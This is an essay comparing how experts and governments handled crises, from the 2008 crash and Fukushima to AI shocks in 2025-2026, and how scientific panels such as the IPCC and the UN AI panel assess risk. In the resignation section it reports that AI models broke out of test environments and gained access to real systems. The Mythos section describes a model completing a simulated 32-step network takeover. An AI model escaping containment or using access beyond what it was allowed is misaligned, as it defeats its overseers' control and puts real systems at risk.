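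Officials faced a real coordination problem over masks and handled it badly. Hospitals were short of masks, and panic buying by the public would have worsened the shortage. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" for the general public, and added that health workers needed them. Many readers noticed that the two reasons were hard to reconcile. On 3 April US health officials began recommending cloth face coverings, and the WHO broadened its own advice in June.

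Scientists still argue about how much masks helped. A trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh found 11% fewer symptomatic infections in villages where researchers promoted surgical masks, while a 2023 Cochrane review of trials was inconclusive. So the mistake in February 2020 was mainly false certainty. Adams could have truthfully said that the evidence was thin and that hospitals needed the masks more, and nobody would have had to retract that in April.

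**The financial crisis.** Before the 2008 crash, the most harmful problem was that experts agreed on a mistaken view. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that the trouble in risky mortgages "seems likely to be contained", and many economists agreed. The International Monetary Fund's own watchdog later found that the Fund had missed the danger because of groupthink and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Raghuram Rajan, the Fund's chief economist, was one of the few prominent people to warn of it. He told a conference of central bankers in 2005 that modern finance might have made the world riskier, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers called his premise "slightly Luddite".

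In September 2008 the problem was more about who had the authority to act. American officials said they had no legal power to rescue Lehman. The economist Laurence Ball, who later studied the records, argues that they had the power and that politics had more to do with the decision. Congress rejected a $700 billion rescue fund, then passed it four days later, after share prices had plunged. At the end of September Ireland guaranteed its banks' debts without consulting its neighbours, whose banks then risked losing deposits to Irish ones. Ireland eventually put about €64 billion into its banks.

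Disagreement among economists was useful at this stage. More than a hundred of them signed a letter criticising the US Treasury's original plan to buy bad assets from banks, and many argued for investing in the banks directly. Britain did this in early October, and the United States followed within a week. If everyone had supported the first plan, the rescue would probably have been worse.

The coordinated action that followed is the best evidence in favor of consensus. On 8 October six central banks, including those of the United States, the euro area and Britain, cut interest rates together. The Federal Reserve also lent dollars to other central banks, and the amount outstanding peaked at more than $580 billion in December. In April 2009 the G20 leaders agreed on a $1.1 trillion package, mostly to help countries in trouble. By then most of their governments were spending heavily to support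 their economies.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the economist John Quiggin argued in a 2017 article that this spending spread partly because economists seemed to agree on it, including some who had previously opposed such policies. That agreement ended when prominent economists and the European Central Bank began calling for cuts, which gave reluctant governments respectable support for changing course. In June 2010 the richer G20 members promised to halve their deficits by 2013.

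The timing fits the argument well, but by 2010 growth had also returned and Greece was in a debt crisis, so some governments would have cut spending whatever economists said. The central banks also had advantages that AI regulators lack, because they had worked together for decades and could create money on their own authority. Consensus probably helped governments agree on a direction, but the first response was fast because the institutions already existed.

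In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Only months earlier, the German government had extended the operating lives of its country's reactors. Within days of the accident, the same government ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer Germany voted to close the rest by 2022.

The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate that Germany's nuclear plant closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of that is the value of lives lost to air pollution, which rose because coal plants replaced much of the nuclear electricity. They conclude that the benefits of the policy could exceed its costs only if nuclear accidents were far more likely or more costly than the evidence suggests.

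In Japan, reactors closed for inspection and stayed closed. Another group of economists, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, estimate that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. That is more than the number of people known to have died from the accident's radiation. Both estimates depend on working out what would have happened otherwise, but ministers in 2011 already knew that burning coal causes deaths.

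Expert disagreement explains little of Germany's decision to leave nuclear power. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants would withstand a flood or a power cut better than Fukushima's had, though it found some older ones poorly protected against a plane crash. The government followed a separate ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, largely because it considered the possible harm from an accident unacceptable. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out, so some of what looks like a policy error may be a difference in values. The haste is harder to defend, because closing coal plants first would have saved lives.

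In a 1999 article, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offer an explanation for this kind of haste. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. A dramatic accident gets people talking, which makes the danger seem more likely and leads to more talk. In the information cascades described earlier, people copy others because they think the others know something. Kuran and Sunstein add a second motive: people with doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Activists, companies and politicians can deliberately feed the process. A cascade can also make a danger seem less likely, when nobody wants to be the first to raise an alarm.

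Germany partly fits this account. A state election took place two weeks after the tsunami, when defending nuclear power would have hurt any politician, and the anti-nuclear Greens won. But Kuran and Sunstein's theory is easy to apply after the fact and hard to test, because justified alarm spreads through the same talk and social pressure as unjustified alarm. Observers can tell them apart only by assessing the danger itself.

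Kuran and Sunstein therefore wanted an official centre to publish reliable information about risks, so that doubters would have something to cite. People now want something similar from an AI panel. Japan's experience suggests that such a body has to earn trust before the shock. A parliamentary investigation found in 2012 that regulators and the plant's owner had colluded for years and put off safety measures they knew the plant needed. When officials later said that other reactors could safely restart, many Japanese had good reason not to believe them.

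## What happened in the AI shocks of 2025 and 2026?

Several sudden events in 2025 and 2026 forced investors, companies and governments to judge quickly how much AI had changed, though AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to Fukushima. Enough time has passed to check some of those judgments.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of its value. That was more than twice the previous record for a one-day loss, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*. Investors were reacting to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that seemed to match the best American models at a small fraction of the cost. If good AI needed far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them and data centres would use less electricity.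 *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that the power company Vistra had lost more than a quarter of its value by mid-afternoon.

Little of this was new on Monday. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and the cost figure came from a December 2024 paper about V3, the model underneath R1. The new development was that DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's download rankings. After that, investors knew about DeepSeek and knew that other investors did too. This fits the theory of public signals, though investors may have just needed a week to read the paper.

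Many of them misread DeepSeek's figure of about $5.58 million, which came from multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its paper that this left out earlier research and experiments. By 28 January, analysts at Bank of America had called the figure "misleading" for much the same reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Professional opinion split within hours. The investor Marc Andreessen called the news "AI's Sputnik moment", while the analyst Dan Ives told clients it was a chance to buy Nvidia shares cheaply. Jay Woods, a market strategist quoted by Opening Bell Daily, said investors were selling "without really knowing the true threat". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would increase demand. If each answer takes a tenth as much computing but people ask for twenty times as many, the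 total computing needed doubles.

The disagreement soon extended to policy. On 29 January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the threat to American AI companies "greatly overstated" and argued for export controls on chips to China. The same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with fewer resources. Amodei had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. But even a neutral panel would have struggled to settle the question, because nobody could observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

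Investors' fears about chip demand proved wrong. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, and the company has since reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, nearly three times its revenue in the quarter that ended the day before the crash. Today's share price is a worse test because it also reflects other events, such as Jensen Huang's resignation (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The other judgement of that week, that Chinese developers could stay fairly close behind American ones despite the controls, has held up better.

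This doesn't prove that investors panicked. A 17% fall would have been about right if the news had added a one-in-three chance that Nvidia's value would halve, and later sales don't rule out that risk. The fall also did little damage outside the stock market, and no government had to rescue anyone. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app within days over its handling of personal data.

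### A story about 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo dated June 2028. In the memo, AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. People who used to earn good salaries stop paying their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the American stock market falls 38%. Citrini called this a scenario, not a prediction.

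The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1%. Thompson's *Nobody Knows Anything* (2026) lists among the larger losses drops of more than 9% each for the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, and 6.6% for DoorDash, a delivery company that the essay had used as an example. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the episode as possibly the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

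WTOP (2026) also blames the day's share price falls on new tariffs that President Trump had just increased. IBM's shares had the most dramatic fall, dropping 13%, their worst since 2000. But The Edge Singapore connects that drop to news about a real product, Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

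Some people commented on the essay without reading it. A strategist at Interactive Brokers admitted relying on news articles about it and never having heard of Citrini before that day. If many traders were in the same position, they were mostly reacting to one another, as in an information cascade. But a small, exploratory study suggests that investors were still distinguishing between companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares the share prices of about 30 companies over the three trading days around 24 February with what their usual relationship to the market would predict. It finds that the sharpest losses were among companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly.

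Two governors of the US Federal Reserve responded to the essay on Tuesday and seemed at first to disagree. Christopher Waller called its claims about jobs overstated. Lisa Cook warned that the Fed might be unable to counter unemployment caused by AI (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). The Fed usually fights unemployment by cutting interest rates, so that people spend more and firms hire more. But if firms can meet the extra demand with AI, lower rates may push up prices without bringing the jobs back.

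Waller was talking about how likely mass job loss was, and Cook about what the Fed could do if it happened, so both could be right. Cook also noted that unemployment was only 4.3% and layoffs were low. A trader who read only the headlines could easily have missed this. The Fed hadn't ignored the subject, since a third governor, Michael Barr, had discussed AI and jobs in a speech six days before the fall (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). The White House's acting chief economist, Pierre Yared, called the essay "science fiction" (Deep News, *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*).

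Outside government, most of the economists who responded publicly rejected the essay's reasoning. Tyler Cowen pointed out that if AI produces a flood of goods and earns its owners billions, somebody must be buying them. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the most detailed reply, which came from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm noted that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that workers' daily use of AI was fairly stable. It also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take enormous computing power, and that the growing demand would raise the price of computing until a person was cheaper than a machine for some tasks.

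A financial markets firm replied three days after the fall, but its reply did not rule out the serious possibility that AI could raise output without raising wages. Cowen's accounting shows that someone must receive the income from AI, but not that workers will. Early in the Industrial Revolution, British output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause".

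So far, the overall figures do not support the essay's gloomy forecast. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the scenario is set in 2028, and hiring of young Americans in occupations exposed to AI has kept weakening. The fall in share prices did little harm by itself. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that a 10% fall lasting until the middle of the year would cut economic growth by about half a percentage point, but the S&P 500 was down less than 2% over the month.

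Thompson argues that a story could move the market because real information was scarce. AI companies don't know exactly what they are building, economists don't know how to model it, and official data arrive slowly. This is plausible, but economists mostly agreed that the essay was wrong and that mass job losses had not begun. They couldn't agree on what 2028 would look like, and no panel could have given investors a reliable answer by Monday morning.

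### Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer it to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

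That week the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger. British financial regulators held talks with the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Authorities in both countries were relying mainly on claims from a company that stood to gain if people believed its model was extraordinarily powerful.

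The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published independent test results within a week, on 13 April. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop it, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

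Other specialists were less impressed. The security company AISLE reported that much smaller models, which anyone could download, also recognised some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when AISLE showed them the relevant piece of code. This result was weaker than it sounded, because finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with finding them.

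This distinction matters a lot to a bank. A flaw is a mistake in a program, and an exploit is a method of using that mistake to break in. Attackers often use publicly known flaws, hoping their victims have not yet installed the fix. A model that turns known flaws into exploits within hours leaves a bank less time to update its systems, even if the model never finds a new flaw. The bank's best response is to install fixes faster. That would not help if the main danger were thousands of unknown flaws, because there would be no fixes to install until someone found them.

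Anthropic's first judgement was therefore partly right. The restriction also looks sensible given what Anthropic could have known in April, because it was easy to reverse and gave defenders some time. It lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) contrasts the forced withdrawal with an executive order from the same month, which had promised a voluntary framework for testing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

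Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the withdrawal was a policy error. If officials had found a dangerous weakness in the safeguards, 19 days without the models may have been worth it. If they had not, businesses lost tools they depended on for no benefit. Either way, disagreement among experts is not an obvious cause of the withdrawal. By June there was decent public evidence that models of this class were better at exploiting flaws, but no agreed rule for how a government should respond to it.

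### A resignation, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

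Better-known people had given similar warnings for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this one spread so much further. It probably did so partly because people had a new reason to listen. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. The resignation letter caused more alarm than those announcements, even though they were stronger evidence because they described things that had happened.

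Coxon's colleagues also agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. In a PBS interview carried by TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar noted that Anthropic's staff could easily have distanced themselves from Coxon. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the staff's replies more shocking than the resignation.

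How much should a politician have trusted these researchers? Coxon had spent three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, though only four months of that at Anthropic. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. He therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its models. The researchers who stayed had seen models that the public had not.

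But Hubinger, like Coxon, is far more pessimistic than the median expert in the LEAP survey, and neither Hubinger's figure nor the survey's is a measurement. Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

By Wednesday afternoon, politicians from both parties had responded. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Republican senator Ted Cruz, who had argued loudly for beating China at AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for senators. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that within days, three senators who had been on opposite sides of the debate supported the same bill. UN human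 rights chief Volker Türk called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety (Fortune, 2026).

None of this amounted to public panic. Axios described the AI companies as "in full panic" because they feared that voters would turn against them before the November elections. Clarke and Chess might see this as a case of elites panicking while the public mostly talks.

On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" but still called the fears a hoax and promised not to let AI development slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

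On 4 October, 20 days after the first "hoax" remark, Trump formally created the task force under a new name, the "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated job was to coordinate the government so that America "continues to lead the World" in superintelligence while protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

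The president's language softened and a new body appeared, but the policy of moving fast changed little. The alarm may have contributed to the softer language and the new body, but so may the elections and a September summit with China that produced a channel for AI incidents.

A shared expert judgement already existed to some extent. The UN panel had published its first report two months earlier, but none of the politicians Axios quoted that week cited it. This is only weak evidence that such panels don't improve the response, since American politicians rarely quote the UN and the report was new. Experts can't yet check either the claim that AI may kill everyone within a decade or the claim that this is a hoax, so neither initial judgement has changed.

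Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, complained in an opinion piece for RealClearWorld that people who warn of an AI apocalypse rarely explain how it would happen, which leaves Congress with nothing to act on. Citrini had explained its warning step by step in February, so economists could challenge each step within three days. Coxon's posts gave critics much less to test. Buccino goes too far when he says that AI doesn't develop goals and that its risks come from human misuse, bad testing and bad incentives, because the summer's incidents involved models doing things their developers had not intended. But he is right that a vague warning is hard to answer, whether or not it is true.

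### AI-assisted attacks, autumn 2026

Cyberattacks began rising in September 2026, though the rise has no exact start date. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was roughly eight times higher in October than in the spring. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but a breach rarely leaves proof of how the attacker wrote the code.

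On 24 November the NCSC confirmed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all those the agency had seen.

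The NCSC's statement was helpful because it pointed to familiar tasks, such as installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping backups that attackers can't reach. This is useful even to a hospital manager with no opinion about where AI is heading. A manager who reads only that AI is attacking hospitals may conclude that nothing can be done, or buy an expensive product that promises to fight AI with AI.

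Caution is warranted because the NCSC can judge only the attacks it has seen, and the most sophisticated ones are the most likely to go unnoticed. Even if good practice would have stopped an attack, a great many organisations don't follow it and won't start within a few weeks. Badly protected small firms could hope to be ignored when attacks were slow and costly, but they can't rely on that when attacks are cheap and automated.

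The judgement also came more than two months after the rise began, so it was not quick. It has held up so far, but only a short time has passed. On 5 December the US Federal Bureau of Investigation warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). If one of those campaigns succeeds against a well-defended power grid, the NCSC will have to revise its view.

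The April restrictions on Mythos kept one very capable model away from criminals for a while, but the attackers that autumn used cheap open models and stolen access instead. A government that had put all its effort into controlling the best model would have missed most of these attacks.

### Comparing the five

These five cases can't prove what caused the reactions. They became well known because the reactions were large, so they leave out alarming AI news that people took calmly. Nobody can observe how September 2026 would have gone if experts had agreed. The cases also differ in so many ways that a reader could find support for almost any theory in one of them. They can still show where disagreement among experts might have done harm, and where something else is a better explanation.

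| Shock | First judgement | How it has held up | Did disagreement among experts worsen the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI will need far fewer chips | Wrong so far | Perhaps a little, over export controls |
| Citrini's essay | AI could soon cause mass unemployment | No sign of it yet, but the essay is about 2028 | Probably not; most economists who replied rejected it, and shares had already fallen |
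| Claude Mythos | The model is too good at hacking to release | Right about exploiting flaws, unclear about finding them | No clear sign; the lack of an agreed rule mattered more |
| Coxon's resignation | AI may kill everyone within a decade, or this is a hoax | Nobody can check yet | Quite possibly |
| AI-assisted attacks | Faster and cheaper, but not new | Right so far | No |

The September alarm is the most likely case of expert disagreement doing harm. Senator Sanders, who wanted to restrain the AI companies, could quote their own researchers, while President Trump, who wanted to go faster, could dismiss those researchers without contradicting most experts' forecasts for the decade. Calvert's model of biased advice predicts roughly this. But Sanders and Trump also want different things, and they would probably have disagreed about AI policy even if every scientist had given the same probability.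 Similarly, better evidence about Chinese chip use would have helped in the export-control dispute after DeepSeek, but the two sides also disagreed about how much American companies should give up to slow China down.

In the two market falls, visibility seems to have mattered more than disagreement. DeepSeek's cost figure was a month old when Nvidia crashed, and Fed governors had discussed AI and unemployment before Citrini did. Share prices moved when everyone was looking at the same thing at once. The models of public signals predict this, and they also suggest that an equally visible statement from someone trustworthy could counter it. On both occasions, the corrections were slower or less prominent than the scare. Bank of America's point about DeepSeek's costs was correct, but it came a day late and was less visible than DeepSeek's app, which had topped an app store.

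Two fairly quick official judgements seem to have helped by giving people accurate, usable information they had lacked, though no one has measured the effect of either. The AI Security Institute's test in April gave governments better evidence than a company's announcement, and the NCSC's statement in November told organisations what to do. Both addressed narrow questions, the first whether a particular model could break into a particular network and the second whether ordinary precautions would have stopped particular attacks. Both came from existing organisations with technical staff and direct access to the model or the incidents.

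Neither organisation needed a general expert consensus on AI. The people who ran the April test could have disagreed about superintelligence and still counted three successes in ten attempts. But speed and authority were not enough on their own. The Commerce Department's June order had both, yet in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so other governments and companies could learn little from the order about which models are dangerous.

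## How do scientific panels build a shared assessment?

Testers can count how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but no single test will show what AI will do to jobs or whether people can keep control of it. For questions like these, governments usually ask a panel of scientists to assess the existing research. Such panels usually follow the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose sea-level figures caused a dispute in 2007. Two international groups now do similar work on AI. Both are much faster than the IPCC, mainly because governments don't have to approve their reports, but this also means that no government has agreed to anything in them.

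### The climate panel

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, and the scientists who write its reports are volunteers. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. Each group's report goes through four stages:

1. Scientists draft an outline, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among the nominees. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries.
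3. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. The 2021 report received more than 78,000 comments.
4. Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room. They accept the chapters behind it as a whole, without editing them.

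The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses two scales to express how sure it is of a finding. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. When the panel can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

These terms show clearly how scientific opinion has changed. In 2001 the IPCC considered it "likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the recent warming. In 2007 it raised this to "very likely". By 2013 it was "extremely likely" (at least 95%) that humans were the main cause, and in 2021 the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Ordinary readers find the terms less clear. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that many people take "very likely"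 to mean well under 90%, and that printing the numbers next to the words helps.

The confidence scale also lets authors report a frightening possibility that they can't agree on. The 2007 summary left rapid ice loss out of its range for sea-level rise. The 2021 summary gave planners a number to consider. It said that a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and marked this as low confidence.

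Line-by-line approval by governments is the IPCC's most unusual step. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, objected, and after a long argument the meeting settled on "discernible". Afterwards, no government in the room could easily dismiss the sentence as the opinion of a few scientists.

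The authors have to confirm that each sentence in an IPCC summary matches the underlying chapters, and they can refuse a government's change that doesn't. But they can't force governments to keep a true sentence. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on international cooperation, according to the economist Robert Stavins, who led work on the chapter behind it. The chapter itself remained, but far fewer people read chapters than summaries. If governments can't agree on a passage, the IPCC explains their differing views and can record them.

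The whole cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Approval also doesn't bind a government permanently. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, although American officials had approved its summaries for decades.

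### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and backed a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

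Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers, who send early drafts to outside specialists. A full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations. The governments' nominees give only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues say the writers consider every group's comments and use them "where appropriate", with full discretion over the content. Saudi Arabia has a nominee on the advisory panel. If that nominee had objected to a word, as the Saudi delegates did in Madrid, the writers could have kept it.

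The contributors include people who disagree strongly in public. Kapoor, one of the writers, and Narayanan, a senior adviser, both consider AI a normal technology. Another senior adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Their disagreement makes it hard to accuse the team of belonging to one camp. But readers can't tell where any of these people stand on a particular sentence, because the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio.

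The January 2025 edition handles a serious disagreement, over the danger that people lose control of AI, by starting with what experts broadly agreed on, which was that existing systems could not cause this. It then says that experts differ greatly about the next several years. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance of it but think it severe enough to deserve attention.

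This wording is honest and clear, but a minister reading it would learn only that three positions exist. She would also want to know how many experts hold each one, why they hold it and what would change their minds. The IPCC's likelihood terms wouldn't solve this, since experts can't pick one term when some of them think an event is implausible and others think it's likely. She would still need the full range of estimates and the reasons behind them.

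The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report draws on scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Progress might slow if data or energy ran short, and it might accelerate if AI began to speed up AI research. Readers can watch for these conditions, which makes them more useful than a bare list of opinions.

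AI changes a lot in a year, so the team also published two short updates in late 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. The team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid overlap with the UN's new panel.

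Governments have stayed fairly involved in the project without endorsing its findings. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords for the 2026 edition, and the UK AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. American support seems to have weakened. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* names the United States among the countries that nominated experts for the first edition, but Bengio and colleagues do not include the United States in their list of countries for the second.

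### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets out the panel's rules. Forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must produce one report a year that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they can add thematic briefs when they see a need.

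More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. Such lists often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American delegate called the artificial intelligence panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

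The resolution says very little about how the panel's members should work. Oweke explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The members describe their mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements", but the resolution only requires them to synthesise and analyse existing research. A future panel could therefore stop recording disagreements without breaking any rule.

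#### What the July report contains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Its members explain the report's "broad consensus" as "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

Without a formula like this, 40 people from very different countries probably couldn't have finished in four months. But the members didn't say which points any of them rejected. They do describe some disputes among scientists in general, such as whether AI interfered in particular elections. To learn what divided the panel itself, readers have to rely on interviews, like the one in which Joelle Barral complained about fearful rhetoric.

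The members were more open about the limits of the evidence. They list several areas in which they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy
- what AI will do to the labour market
- how far AI helps non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons
- the environmental cost of AI, which nobody measures in a standard way
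- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
- whether the many existing rules and codes for AI work in practice
- what years of using AI do to people and societies

The first item is the most useful because the members explain why productivity forecasts diverge. Economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new kinds of work will appear. A government that reads this knows what to measure. The other items mostly describe missing data, and it is often unclear whether experts disagree or don't know. Human control over AI is not on the list, even though the members write elsewhere in the report that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

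Military AI, by contrast, is missing because the resolution limits the panel to the "non-military domain", which the members take to exclude autonomous weapons and any military use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Some governments might never have accepted the panel without this limit. But if two armies' AI systems misread each other, they could cause one of the most dangerous shocks, and the panel would have no assessment of it to give governments.

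#### Two briefs since July

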